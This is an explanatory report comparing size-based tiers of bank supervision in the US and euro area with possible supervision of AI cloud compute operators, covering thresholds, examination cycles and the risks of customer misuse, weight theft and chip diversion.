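# Setting supervisory intensity by firm size for AI cloud operators: what bank supervision shows

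## What supervisors do, and why size decides how much of it a firm gets

Bank supervisors are officials who examine and monitor individual banks. The attention a bank gets depends largely on its size. Supervisors watch the largest banks all year, while a small bank may see examiners once every year or two.

The companies that run the computing power behind AI also vary widely in size, from Amazon and Google down to small firms that rent out a modest number of chips. A government that wanted to supervise these compute operators would have to decide, as bank supervisors do, how closely to watch each one. Bank-style supervision of compute operators is a proposal. No existing law requires it, and as of December 2026 no government appears to practice it.

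### Rules and examiners

Regulation means writing the rules that every bank of a given type must follow. Supervision means examining and monitoring individual banks. Hsu (2024), in *Evolving Bank Supervision*, a speech he gave as acting head of a US bank supervisor, compared regulation to speed limits and supervision to safe driving. A driver can stay under the limit and still follow the next car too closely. Examiners check more than whether a bank obeys the rules because, according to the Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision*, no set of rules can anticipate every risk or every failure to manage one. They also judge how well the bank understands and controls its own risks, and require corrective action when it does so badly.

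Three federal agencies supervise banks in the United States: the Federal Reserve (the central bank), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, which Hsu led) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Each is responsible for banks with a different kind of legal charter, and state agencies also supervise some banks.

In a bank examination, as the Atlanta Fed's *Understanding the Fed* (2025) describes it, examiners tell the bank which documents they want and whom they will interview. They read the documents, assess the bank's processes and talk to its executives. They then set out any problems in a confidential report, with guidance on how to correct them. The bank has to fix the problems itself. The examiners follow up but do not run the bank. A bank that leaves problems unfixed can receive a lower supervisory rating.

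What supervisors learn also helps improve the rules. Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues (2017), in *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*, point out that supervisors see new products and risks early and can show rule-writers where a rule is missing or out of date. That would be very useful in the AI industry, where practice changes faster than most rulebooks.

Cloud companies are already subject to several kinds of law, including data protection rules and duties to report child sexual abuse material (Heim, Fist and colleagues, *Governing Through the Cloud*, 2024). But no examiners visit each provider on a schedule to judge how well it manages the risks of AI.

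### Periodic and continuous supervision

Under periodic supervision, officials examine a firm at fixed intervals and monitor it lightly through reports in between. The OCC (2025) must by law carry out a full on-site examination of every bank it supervises every 12 to 18 months, and it also relies on quarterly monitoring. At a small-town bank that takes deposits and makes mortgage and business loans, a team of examiners checks the loan files and accounts, then writes a report. For most of the year, no examiners are on site, and officials follow the bank's reports from their own offices.

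An interim rule described in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026), a joint announcement with the other two agencies, lets more small banks qualify for the longer, 18-month examination cycle, but only if they count as well managed and well capitalized. Supervisors continue to monitor them offsite between visits. The agencies justify the lighter schedule by the time and money it saves simple, low-risk firms.

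Under continuous supervision, by contrast, a standing team monitors a single firm all year and runs several examinations of it in that time. The Federal Reserve has a Dedicated Supervisory Team for each of the eight US banks it considers the greatest risks to the country's financial stability, including JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup. The OCC keeps staff on site continuously at the largest institutions it supervises, according to its *Large and Global Financial Institutions*.

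Eisenbach and colleagues describe such teams from inside the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In 2014 each team had 8 to 21 people, 12 on average. Specialists in particular risks, such as bad loans or a shortage of cash, added about nine more per firm, so roughly twenty officials were dedicated to each company. A senior officer dealt with the chief executive and the board. Financial analysts followed earnings and capital and talked regularly to the chief financial officer, while other members studied the main business lines or internal governance. For years the teams had their own offices inside the banks. The Federal Reserve rotates team members, generally within five years, partly to keep them from adopting the bank's point of view.

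A standing team still conducts formal examinations. The Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Operating Manual* (2025), the internal handbook for the program covering those eight banks, divides an examination into preparation, execution, conclusion and follow-up. The Federal Reserve has since renamed the program the GSIB program, for "global systemically important banks". Some examinations cover one bank, while others, called horizontal examinations, cover the same subject at several banks at once. Hsu traces the current emphasis on horizontal examinations to the 2008 financial crisis, when it became clear that a single on-site team, however skilled, could not keep up with a global bank.

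A bank usually moves from one treatment to another when it crosses a threshold, which is the value of some measure, most often total assets, at which stricter treatment begins. US rules contain dozens of thresholds and sort the larger banks into four categories. Labonte and Perkins (2021), in *Over the Line*, a report for the US Congress, note that a single number is appealing because nobody has to argue about which side of the line a bank is on, and a bank has fewer ways to reorganize itself to escape the stricter group.

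### Why bigger banks get more attention

Large banks get more supervision partly because their failure harms more people. When a small bank fails, the deposit insurance fund takes a modest loss and taxpayers face little risk. When a large bank fails, panic can spread to the markets where other banks borrow, credit can dry up across the economy, and the government may be pushed into a bailout. Marsh (2025) draws this contrast in *How Should Bank Supervision and Regulation Be Tailored?* and concludes that asset size, despite its faults, may be the best practical basis for sorting banks.

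The argument for supervising larger banks more closely is based on how much damage a failure would do and does not address how likely one is. Marsh thinks small banks may fail more often because they tend to lend in one region or to one kind of borrower. Many small banks in the southwestern United States, for example, failed in the 1980s after oil prices fell. Some small banks also run unusual businesses that need closer supervision than their size would suggest. Small failures can add up. Labonte and Perkins note that more than a thousand institutions, most of them small, failed in the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s and early 1990s, at a cost to taxpayers of about $124 billion by one estimate.

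The other reason is that much of the cost of dealing with rules and examiners is fixed, or nearly so. Labonte and Perkins imagine a bank with a staff of 20 that has to hire an accountant to comply with a new regulation, which increases its workforce by 5%. At a large bank that already has departments of accountants, the same requirement would make little difference. A requirement can therefore be worth its cost at a large bank but not at a small one.

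Supervisors have their own version of this problem, because an examiner who spends a month at a small bank is unavailable to a large one. Hsu says it takes upwards of five years to become a fully commissioned examiner at the OCC, and the people who lead its large-bank examinations average 29 years at the agency. Examiners are also getting scarcer. The Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervision and regulation division from nearly 500 authorized posts to about 350 by the end of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025). Alix, research director at the trade publisher Bank Director, cites the FDIC's inspector general as finding that the agency lost 20% of its staff in 2025. A new supervisor of compute operators would be worse off than these agencies because it would start with no experienced examiners.

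### Hyperscalers, neoclouds and resellers

Compute operators fall roughly into three kinds. Hyperscalers are the largest data-center owners: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and usually Oracle. The research group Epoch AI estimates that these five held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Most rent capacity to customers and also use much of it themselves. Meta has no cloud division but is included because of the data centers it owns.

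Neoclouds are newer and smaller companies built mainly to rent out AI chips. Epoch AI's *FAQ* names CoreWeave as the largest, followed by others such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, and counts at least dozens more. GPU resellers are smaller still, and they rent out a modest number of AI chips or resell capacity that someone else owns. GPU stands for graphics processing unit, the type of chip that does most AI work. These categories overlap. Microsoft, for instance, rents some capacity from neoclouds and passes it on to its own customers, so a hyperscaler can also act as a reseller.

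Often one company builds the AI and another operates the hardware it runs on. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the hardware they use. They rent the rest from operators such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave. A supervisor of compute operators would therefore learn about the developers mostly through the operators' records.

Comparing operators takes a common unit, because a count of chips treats an old chip and a new one as equals. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* takes the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second, using numbers stored in 8 bits. For an operator with several types of chip, the total is

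$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \sum_i n_i \times \frac{s_i}{1979}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of chips of type $i$ and $s_i$ is the speed of each, in trillions of operations per second. Google's TPUv7 chip is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them come to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These are speeds on paper. Two operators with the same total can get quite different amounts of useful work done, depending on the task.

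### What a supervisor of compute operators would watch for

Bank examiners worry mostly about whether the bank itself will lose money, run out of cash or break the law. With a compute operator, the main worry is what other people do with its machines.

A customer might use a cloud operator's hardware to train a dangerous model, such as one that could help someone carry out a serious attack. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably detect large training runs from billing records and basic data on how customers use the hardware, and work out how much computing each run consumed. Without access to the customer's own code and data, providers could not tell what data went into the model or whether the developer had tested it for dangerous abilities. A customer might also misuse a finished model, and the operator can defend against this by knowing who its customers are and being able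 to cut them off. Heim and colleagues give the example of an AI system that spreads like a computer worm, which a provider should be able to disable.

Preventing model theft depends on the operator's own security. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them off the operator's machines has the model. The last harm is chip diversion, in which hardware reaches buyers whom export rules are meant to exclude. Epoch AI considers this common enough to publish a separate estimate of the Nvidia chips smuggled into mainland China.

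Heim and colleagues would have providers secure their systems, keep records, verify what customers tell them, and enforce the rules by refusing service. The bank model would add officials who examine whether each provider does those jobs well.

It is much less clear that such officials should sort operators by size. A bank's assets are a fair guide to the damage its failure would do, but an operator's stock of chips is a fair guide to only some of the harms above. Size matters for training a frontier model, which takes tens of thousands of AI chips, so a small reseller cannot host it unless a customer can split the work among many operators. Size also matters if an attack on a big provider could knock out the services that depend on it. But stolen weights do the same damage whether they came from a large data center or a small one. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training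 it, so a good deal of misuse is possible on a small operator's chips. And a firm that exists to buy chips and ship them on illegally may never hold many at once.

Money laundering is a closer parallel from banking, because the harm also comes from the customer and a small bank can launder a lot of money. Heim and colleagues cite anti-money-laundering rules as a precedent because they already require financial firms to keep records, verify identities and block illicit payments. Their proposal still focuses on providers large enough to support frontier AI, which makes sense if dangerous training is the main concern. They also warn that AI work could move to countries with weaker oversight. It could also move within a country, from closely supervised operators to lightly supervised ones.

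The cost argument for supervising small firms lightly applies to AI cloud operators almost as well as it does to banks. An examination would burden a reseller with 20 employees about as much as it burdens a bank with 20 employees. In banking, the firms that can least afford supervision are also the ones whose failure does the least damage, so both reasons support lighter supervision of small firms. But a small compute operator might be unable to afford close supervision and still be the one that the most dangerous customer chooses.

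## How US rules and the Federal Reserve sort banks by size

US officials use one set of size thresholds to decide which written rules a bank must follow and another to decide who examines it and how often. The two sets match at $100 billion in assets and at the very top, but differ elsewhere. Anyone designing tiers for compute operators would face both decisions and could use different thresholds for each.

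### From one line to four categories

Congress set the first important size threshold in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its response to the 2008 financial crisis. Bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks, had to meet stricter standards if they had $50 billion or more in total assets. These standards covered capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) and liquidity (cash and assets a bank can quickly sell for cash). The companies also had to go through a yearly stress test, in which the Federal Reserve estimates what a bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession, and file plans for how they could be wound down in an orderly way if they failed.

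The Dodd-Frank Act let the Federal Reserve set tougher standards for bigger banks, but did not let it exempt any bank above the $50 billion asset threshold. A regional lender with $50 billion in assets therefore came under the same part of the law as JPMorgan Chase, which was about fifty times as large. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the law is named after, later said the threshold was too low.

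In 2018, Congress raised the asset threshold for stricter regulation in the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act. Banks with less than $100 billion in assets left the stricter regime immediately. Banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion were to leave 18 months later, unless the Federal Reserve decided to keep particular standards for them. The stricter standards remained compulsory for banks with $250 billion or more. Congress also changed "may" to "shall" in the 2010 law, so the Federal Reserve now had to vary its standards with a bank's size and risk.

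The Federal Reserve responded in October 2019 with four categories of banks, which US officials call the tailoring framework. Lael Brainard, then a Fed governor, voted against it because she thought it went further than the law required and weakened safeguards at the core of the system.

| Category | How a bank gets in | Main requirements of the 2019 framework |
|---|---|---|
| IV | $100 billion in total assets | Federal Reserve stress test every two years, yearly capital plan, internal liquidity tests |
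| III | $250 billion in total assets, or $100 billion plus $75 billion in nonbank assets, short-term wholesale funding or off-balance-sheet exposure | Federal Reserve stress test every year, an extra limit on borrowing, standard liquidity ratios (sometimes at a reduced level), a plan for orderly failure |
| II | $700 billion in total assets, or $100 billion plus $75 billion in cross-border activity | The bank's own stress test every year, full liquidity ratios, capital rules written for international banks |
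| I | A high enough systemic-importance score | Additional capital, a tighter limit on borrowing, long-term debt that can absorb losses if the bank fails |

Each higher category in the table mostly adds to the requirements of the one below. The $75 billion figures are thresholds for risk indicators, which can put a bank in a higher category than its total assets would. Northern Trust, a Chicago bank that looks after investments for institutions around the world, is in Category II because of its cross-border business, although its total assets are well under $250 billion. Among the other indicators, short-term wholesale funding is money borrowed for short periods from other financial firms and large investors, who tend to withdraw it faster than ordinary depositors do. Off-balance-sheet exposure includes promises to lend that customers have not yet used.

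The indicators apply only to banks with at least $100 billion in assets, so a bank with $90 billion stays out of the categories however risky its funding is. This floor makes sense if the danger is a crisis spreading from a large failure. It would work less well for compute operators, because a customer can misuse a finished model on a small operator's chips. A compute supervisor could use similar indicators, for instance by moving an operator to a stricter category if it stores a leading developer's model weights, but would probably want a much lower floor or none.

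### Getting into a category and out again

A bank enters a category when the average of its last four quarterly figures reaches the category's threshold. To leave, it must report a figure below the threshold in each of four consecutive quarters. For example, a bank that reports assets of $92 billion, $98 billion, $104 billion and $110 billion has an average of $101 billion, so it enters Category IV. If it reports $96 billion, $97 billion, $101 billion and $98 billion over the next year, its average falls to $98 billion, but it stays in Category IV because it reported $101 billion in one quarter.

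Averaging prevents a brief spike in deposits from changing a bank's rules, and the harder exit prevents a bank near the line from going in and out every few months. The price is delay. For a firm whose size grows by a constant factor $g$ each quarter, the four-quarter average is

$$\bar{A} = A \times \frac{1 + g^{-1} + g^{-2} + g^{-3}}{4}$$

where $A$ is the latest figure. A bank growing 10% a year is just under 4% over the line when its average reaches it. A firm that doubles every year is 27% over. The delay is a little more than four months in both cases, but the fast-growing firm gets much further past the line in that time. Banks also get a transition period after they enter a category before some of the requirements apply. Few banks double in a year. A young AI cloud company might, and a supervisor who borrowed the bank formula would often be working from an out-of-date picture of it.

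### The systemic-importance score

Total assets do not determine who is in Category I. The Federal Reserve scores the largest banks using a method developed by the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors. The score combines twelve indicators in five groups, each worth a fifth of the total:

- size;
- dealings with other financial firms;
- services that customers could not easily get elsewhere, such as handling payments or holding securities for investors;
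- complexity;
- cross-border activity.

Leaving aside a cap on the third group, the formula is

$$S = 10{,}000 \times \sum_{k=1}^{12} w_k \frac{x_k}{X_k}$$

where $x_k$ is the bank's own figure for indicator $k$, $X_k$ is the total for a worldwide sample of large banks, and $w_k$ is the weight. A US bank with a score of 130 or more is a global systemically important bank, or GSIB. A bank that accounted for exactly 1.3% of the world total on every indicator would score 130.

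Two of the eight US GSIBs, State Street and Bank of New York Mellon, hold huge amounts of securities for other investors. State Street's assets are less than a tenth of JPMorgan Chase's. U.S. Bancorp was nearly twice State Street's size in 2025 but was not a GSIB, because it is mostly an ordinary domestic lender. The score therefore picks out banks that others depend on, even when their own balance sheets are fairly small. Some compute operators may be like State Street in this way, if their shutdown would stop many services.

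A second formula helps set the GSIB surcharge, the additional capital these banks must hold. It counts short-term wholesale funding instead of hard-to-replace services, and most of its indicators use fixed coefficients instead of shares of a world total. Its surcharge starts at 1% of the bank's risk-weighted assets and rises by half a percentage point for every further 100 points of score. The bank must meet the higher of the two formulas' surcharges.

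Fixed coefficients become outdated. If the economy and a bank both grow 5% a year, after five years the bank's dollar figures are 28% higher and its score has risen, although it is no larger relative to the economy. A score based on shares avoids this problem, but it can rise because a bank's competitors shrank. In the AI industry, outdated coefficients would be a much worse problem than shrinking competitors, because total computing capacity grows much faster than the economy.

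Both formulas have used mostly year-end figures, so a bank can lower its score by trimming some positions for a few weeks in December. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), a Federal Reserve proposal of March 2026 would recalibrate the coefficients, index the surcharge to economic growth and replace year-end values with daily or monthly averages. For compute operators, an average over the year would similarly be harder to manipulate than a count of chips on one known day.

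### Who examines which bank

The Federal Reserve divides its supervisory work into portfolios, each with its own examiners. Community banks have less than $10 billion in assets, and regional banks have between $10 billion and $100 billion. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*, the Large and Foreign Banking Organization program covers US banks with $100 billion or more that are not global systemically important banks (GSIBs), along with foreign banks that have at least $100 billion in US assets. The GSIB program covers the eight US GSIBs.

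These groups only partly match the rule categories. Banks in Categories II, III and IV are all in the same portfolio, so a bank with $110 billion in assets and one with $650 billion follow quite different rules but are supervised under the same program. Banks with $9 billion and $11 billion follow broadly similar capital rules but are in different portfolios. This makes some sense, because an agency can add a tier to its rules with few extra resources, while another supervisory program needs its own managers, staff and procedures.

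A bank that grows into a new supervisory portfolio gets new supervisors, who have to learn about it from the beginning. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology startups, grew from about $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to about $211 billion two years later. The Federal Reserve moved it from the regional portfolio to the large-bank portfolio in 2021. Its new supervisors issued their first ratings of the bank in August 2022, and the bank failed in March 2023. Its first Federal Reserve stress test was not due until 2024.

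The Federal Reserve published a review of the failure in April 2023, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. The review found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and were too slow to make it fix the ones they found. Barr concluded that supervision needed to intensify at the right pace as a firm grows. This suggests that a compute supervisor should bring in the more intensive team before an operator reaches the size threshold. A forecast based on signed power contracts or chip orders could give the supervisor some warning.

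### A year in the top program

The Federal Reserve set up its program for supervising the largest banks in 2010, after the financial crisis exposed failures in how it supervised them. The program was formerly called LISCC, after the Large Institution Supervision Coordinating Committee, which coordinates it. The April 2025 operating manual divides the year into planning, examinations and ratings, in that order. Some practices have changed since then, but no other public document describes continuous supervision of the largest US banks in as much detail.

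Each bank's dedicated team works with specialist programs that cut across all eight banks. Four of these programs assess the banks' capital, liquidity, governance and controls, and preparation for failure. A fifth watches for new risks and gives no ratings. The program leaders propose the coming year's examinations to an operating committee of senior officers from several regional Reserve Banks and from headquarters in Washington. The committee reviews the full list by subject and by bank, so it can see whether one bank would get six examinations or one subject would get none.

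Rules or standing guidance require some of the examinations. For the rest, according to the Federal Reserve's manual, staff consider whether someone has raised a particular concern, whether something has gone wrong at the bank or a similar one, and whether anyone has reviewed the subject recently. They can change the plan during the year with approval from program leaders.

Preparation for an examination generally begins eight to twelve weeks before it starts. The examiner in charge writes a memo on what the examination will cover and which questions each examiner must answer, and senior colleagues review it at least 50 days before the start. The bank then gets a letter asking for documents and meetings, and has at least 30 days to respond. In the last week before the start, the examiners read what the bank has sent.

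After the core work closes, each examiner has seven days to draft a memo of conclusions, and the examiner in charge has 21 days to combine these into a single draft. Senior colleagues then test the proposed findings, and staff record any serious disagreement and report it to their superiors. The final letter must reach the bank within 60 days of the close. The paperwork before and after an examination can take 110 days or more, counting from the review of the scope memo and not including the examination itself.

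For urgent matters, a team of three to five examiners can do a narrower review with less paperwork. An AI cloud supervisor would often need this faster review, because an operator might open a new data center or take on a major customer within four months.

Under the manual, supervisors can examine several banks on one subject by sending one team to all of them or by having different teams put the same questions to each bank. A single team suits new activities, or subjects that supervisors do not yet understand well, because it sees the full range of what banks do. Almost every subject would fit that description for a new compute supervisor. It could learn more about how operators verify customers by sending one team to five operators than by sending five teams that do not share their findings.

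The dedicated team's monitoring between examinations can prompt a new examination, but its findings do not count toward a rating. Officials formally examine the bank, with questions set out in advance, before they lower its rating.

**Findings and ratings.** The Federal Reserve calls a problem that a bank must correct a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is more serious. At least once a year, it rates each bank on capital, on liquidity, and on governance and controls. Each rating has four grades, from "broadly meets expectations" down to "deficient-2". A bank with poor ratings can lose its "well managed" status, and then may not be free to make certain acquisitions or start new businesses.

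The dedicated team, which knows the bank best, recommends its rating. Committees with members from across the Federal Reserve then review the recommendation, and the chair of the operating committee is accountable for the decision. This should make it harder for a team that has grown close to a bank to protect it, and it helps keep ratings comparable across the eight banks. The process takes a great deal of internal review, and a supervisor of three or four hyperscalers would struggle to run so many committees, but it could still give the final decision to someone outside the standing team.

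### Twelve or eighteen months at a small bank

Examiners rate a small bank every 12 or 18 months using a system called CAMELS, which stands for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They grade each part, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (best) to 5. Where the Federal Reserve supervises a bank jointly with a state, the state agency may lead every other examination, so the Federal Reserve may lead a small bank's examination only once every two or three years.

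Congress has repeatedly raised the size limit for the longer cycle. Until December 2015 it was $500 million in assets. A law passed that month doubled it to $1 billion, and the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC (2016) put the change into their rules. The 2018 law raised it to $3 billion (OCC, *Expanded Examination Cycle for Certain Small Insured Depository Institutions*, 2018). In 2026 Congress doubled it again, to $6 billion, in the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act. The limit has risen twelvefold in under eleven years, while consumer prices have risen by less than half. Inflation therefore explains only a small part of the increase, and most of it reflects a decision to examine more banks less often.

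The latest increase in the limit took effect on September 14, 2026. The agencies estimate that it makes up to 188 more banks eligible (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*), bringing the total to 4,016 (Gayed, 2026, *The Bank Exam Cycle Just Doubled. The Risk Test Did Not*). A bank below the limit must also meet the tests for management and capital, not be under a formal enforcement order, and not have recently changed hands. The agencies can still examine an eligible bank sooner.

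Size is only the first test, and a bank can lose the lighter schedule through its own conduct. A similar rule would be useful for supervising GPU resellers. A supervisor could examine most of them rarely but visit immediately after a change of owner, which may be the only visible sign that someone has bought a small company to get access to its chips.

US regulators do not share a single size threshold for continuous supervision. The Federal Reserve keeps dedicated teams only for the GSIBs, while the FDIC long used $10 billion in assets as its threshold for continuous examination. The OCC has been widening its definition of a community bank. Moore & Van Allen's *OCC bulletins and proposed rules provide relief for community banks* describes a proposal to give well-capitalized banks with less than $30 billion in assets access to faster, simpler procedures. The proposal would not change the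 examination cycle set by law. Starting in January 2026, however, the OCC dropped community bank examination steps that its own policy, but not the law, had required.

### Bowman's changes

Michelle Bowman became the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision in June 2025 and has changed both how examiners work and how the Federal Reserve sorts banks. *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Aiken and Williams, 2025), a memo to staff that the Federal Reserve published that November, sets out her approach. Under it, examiners should concentrate on material financial risks, meaning those that could seriously damage a bank's finances, and spend less time on procedures and documents that pose no such threat.

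Several instructions follow from this:

- Examiners must describe a required correction specifically enough that an ordinary reader can tell what is wrong and what would count as fixing it.
- They should generally accept an internal audit's word that a bank has fixed a problem, provided they rate the audit department satisfactory. They should also close the matter without waiting to see whether the fix lasts.
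- Federal Reserve staff must rely on the work of a subsidiary bank's main supervisor unless that is impossible.
- Examinations across several large banks should stop unless a senior official finds that the benefits of a particular one outweigh its costs.

Bowman argues that examiners have limited time, and that attention to minor paperwork keeps them from acting early on the risks that bring banks down. Barr, her predecessor and still a governor, argued in a speech that November that cutting staff and steering examiners away from weaknesses in management would make it harder for them to act before dangerous risks build up. A bank's accounts often look healthy while its management worsens, so a supervisor who waits for financial damage may be too late.

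Bowman's approach would partly suit compute operators, because a small cloud company could act on a specific finding, such as a failure to verify the owners of six named customers, much more easily than on a finding that its "risk culture" is weak. Her financial test fits poorly, because an operator can make excellent profits while renting chips to someone who should not have them. That failure would be in the kind of procedure that the memo tells examiners to give less attention. A compute supervisor could keep the idea of materiality but apply it to harm from misuse or theft.

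Scaling back examinations that cover several firms would also be a mistake in an industry with few settled standards. Under its new policy, the Federal Reserve still allows them when the benefits exceed the costs to the banks and to itself (*Global Systemically Important Banks*, updated February 2026). It published the first of its manuals for the program in December 2025, before staff had amended it to match the new principles (Federal Reserve, 2025), so the manual's account of a typical year probably includes more of these examinations than banks now get.

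Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, reported in October that Bowman would also reorganize the Federal Reserve's supervision staff into five regions, each with one leader. In January she had said she was considering overseeing community banks separately from regional and larger ones, according to American Banker's *Bowman details regulatory relief agenda for community banks*. Some critics feared that a retreat from proactive oversight would let risks accumulate.

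Some related rule changes are now final. A November 2025 rule lets a large bank keep its "well managed" status with a single "deficient-1" rating, as long as its other two ratings are better. An April 2026 rule lowers an optional, simplified capital requirement for community banks from 9% to 8% (Federal Reserve, *Regulatory Developments*, 2026). The OCC (2026) and the FDIC published a final rule in September on unsafe practices and matters requiring attention at the institutions they supervise. The Federal Reserve (2026) completed its changes to the stress tests on September 30.

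The three capital proposals of March 2026 were still not final in early December. The first would give the largest international banks one method of calculating their capital requirement instead of two. The second would revise the requirements for other banks and make certain large ones count unrealized gains and losses on some securities. The third would change the GSIB surcharge. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported on December 1 that Bowman expected to finalize the capital and surcharge rules shortly. In May the agencies had also proposed focusing CAMELS ratings on material financial risk.

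### Keeping the lines up to date

The dollar thresholds may change next. *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that Bowman said in June 2026 that the lines between the large-bank categories would move soon, and that banks hoped the thresholds would be linked automatically to economic growth. *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks* (Walker, 2026) names American Express and Deutsche Bank's US business among the biggest beneficiaries.

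By December the Federal Reserve was still drafting a proposal to adjust the fixed dollar thresholds in its regulations every five years. Bowman argues, according to EconoTimes, that a fixed threshold covers more banks as prices and the economy grow, even if those banks have not become larger or riskier relative to everyone else. Some thresholds have stayed the same for four decades. The FDIC had already adopted a rule in late 2025 that links some of its thresholds to consumer prices. Williams (2026) reported in September, in *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill*, that Senator Katie Britt planned a bill to index bank thresholds more widely.

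If Congress had linked the $50 billion threshold it set in 2010 to consumer prices, the threshold would now be roughly $75 billion, or a little over $100 billion if linked to the size of the US economy. Both figures are far below the $250 billion at which the law now requires the stricter standards, so indexing can account for only part of the loosening since 2010.

Adjusting thresholds automatically means Congress and the agencies don't have to revisit them every few years, but it works only if the index tracks the risk. For banks, the size of the economy is a reasonable index, because the damage from a failure depends on how large the bank is relative to the economy around it. For compute operators, neither prices nor the economy would keep pace with the growth in chips. A threshold tied to total AI computing capacity would keep the number of closely supervised operators fairly stable.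 However, it would also let operators have more computing each year while staying below the threshold, and the computing needed to train a dangerous model does not rise just because the industry has more chips.

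## How European supervisors scale their attention

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the euro area banks that EU law classes as significant, including any bank that grows large enough. National authorities, such as BaFin in Germany, supervise less significant banks under the ECB's oversight. Supervisors further sort these less significant banks by size, complexity and risk. Both divisions follow the principle of proportionality, which holds that rules and supervision should match a bank's size, importance and risk.

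### Significant and less significant banks

A bank is significant if it has more than €30 billion in total assets. A smaller bank can also be significant if:

- its assets exceed 20% of its country's yearly economic output and are at least €5 billion;
- its national authority considers it important to the national economy and the ECB agrees;
- it has subsidiaries in more than one participating country and a large share of its business crosses borders;
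- it has requested or received direct aid from the euro area's rescue funds;
- it is one of the three most significant banks in its country.

The ECB can also take over supervision of any less significant bank if it thinks this is necessary to keep standards high and consistent.

These other routes matter most in small countries. Malta's yearly output is a little over €20 billion, so a Maltese bank with €5 billion in assets passes the 20% test. A German bank would need more than €800 billion, and would have crossed the €30 billion line long before. A government supervising compute operators could use a similar test, because an operator that is tiny by world standards might own most of the AI chips in a small country, and hospitals and ministries there might depend on it.

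The ECB directly supervises roughly 110 significant banks. There were 1,828 less significant banks in the third quarter of 2025, according to the ECB (2026), down from 1,864 at the end of 2024, largely because of mergers in Germany. This lower tier makes up about 94% of all the banks but holds around 15% of the assets. On average, a significant bank is about ninety times as large as a less significant one.

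The split varies a lot by country. Germany and Austria together have 77% of the less significant banks, many of them local savings or cooperative banks. Less significant banks hold more than a third of banking assets in Germany, Austria, Luxembourg and Malta, but only 1.5% in France. BaFin therefore supervises a much larger share of its country's banking system without the ECB than the French authority does.

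Each significant bank has a Joint Supervisory Team of staff from the ECB and the national authorities. Under a plan the ECB adopted in 2023, these teams spread their work over several years instead of examining everything every year, and can spend more time on a bank's most serious risks (ECB, *Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience*, 2025).

For the lower tier, the ECB writes common guidelines, compares results across countries and follows up when it finds weaknesses. In December 2025, it adopted a guideline on how national authorities should treat old bad loans at less significant banks. The guideline is considerably milder than the similar approach the ECB had already used at significant banks for several years. The ECB and the national authorities also run an exercise to identify less significant banks whose main businesses are growing quickly. A compute supervisor would need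 a similar exercise, because a reseller could become a sizable neocloud between two scheduled examinations.

A single year-end figure above €30 billion can make a bank significant. It generally returns to its national supervisor only after staying below the criteria for three years in a row. This asymmetry makes sense for a supervisor that worries more about missing a large bank than about watching a shrinking one for too long.

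### Nine tests for a small and non-complex bank

EU banking rules define a "small and non-complex institution", which gets simpler requirements, mainly for reporting. The ECB's *Supervisory approach and methodologies* lists nine criteria, and a bank must meet all of them:

1. It is not a large institution, for example one of the three largest in its country.
2. Its total assets averaged no more than €5 billion over the previous four years.
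3. It does not have to prepare a full plan for its own recovery or orderly failure.
4. Its trading book, the securities and other positions it holds to trade, is small. The current limits are €50 million and 5% of its assets.
5. Its derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate) amount to no more than 5% of its assets on and off the balance sheet, and those it holds for trading to no more than 2%.
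6. More than 75% of its assets and liabilities are with counterparties in the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.
7. It does not use its own statistical models to calculate its capital requirements.
8. It accepts the classification.
9. Its supervisor has not rejected the classification.

Only the first two criteria measure size directly. The next five mostly test whether the bank's business is simple, so a €1 billion bank with a big derivatives operation does not qualify.

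The last two let either the bank or its supervisor refuse the lighter treatment. A bank might refuse it because it expects to outgrow it soon or wants to reassure investors. A small AI cloud company might also volunteer for closer supervision, since a developer looking for somewhere safe to store its model weights would probably value a good examination record. The supervisor can refuse the lighter treatment to banks that pass the numerical tests but are still too risky or too important for simpler rules.

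Banks mostly classify themselves. They check whether they meet the criteria and tell their national authority when their status changes, although the authority can also classify them itself. This works reasonably well for banks, which already send supervisors detailed accounts. It would work poorly for compute operators, because a firm that rents chips to forbidden customers would readily classify itself as simple.

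The four-year average also lags behind a growing bank's current size. A bank whose assets were €3.5 billion, €4.3 billion, €5.2 billion and €6.2 billion at the end of the last four years has an average of €4.8 billion, so it still counts as small. The US categories use an average of four quarters, which makes the delay much shorter. By the time its four-year average reaches the line, a bank growing 10% a year is about 15% over it, and a company that doubles every year is at more than twice the line. For AI clouds, a supervisor would do better to use the latest figure.

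Less significant banks with €3 billion or less in assets also send only part of the usual financial data, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB adopts regulation to amend reporting*. The ECB later found that it needed more data on these banks for its oversight, and amended the reporting rules. Lighter reporting saves small firms money, but if they report too little, the supervisor can't tell which of them need a closer look.

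### High-impact and high-risk lists

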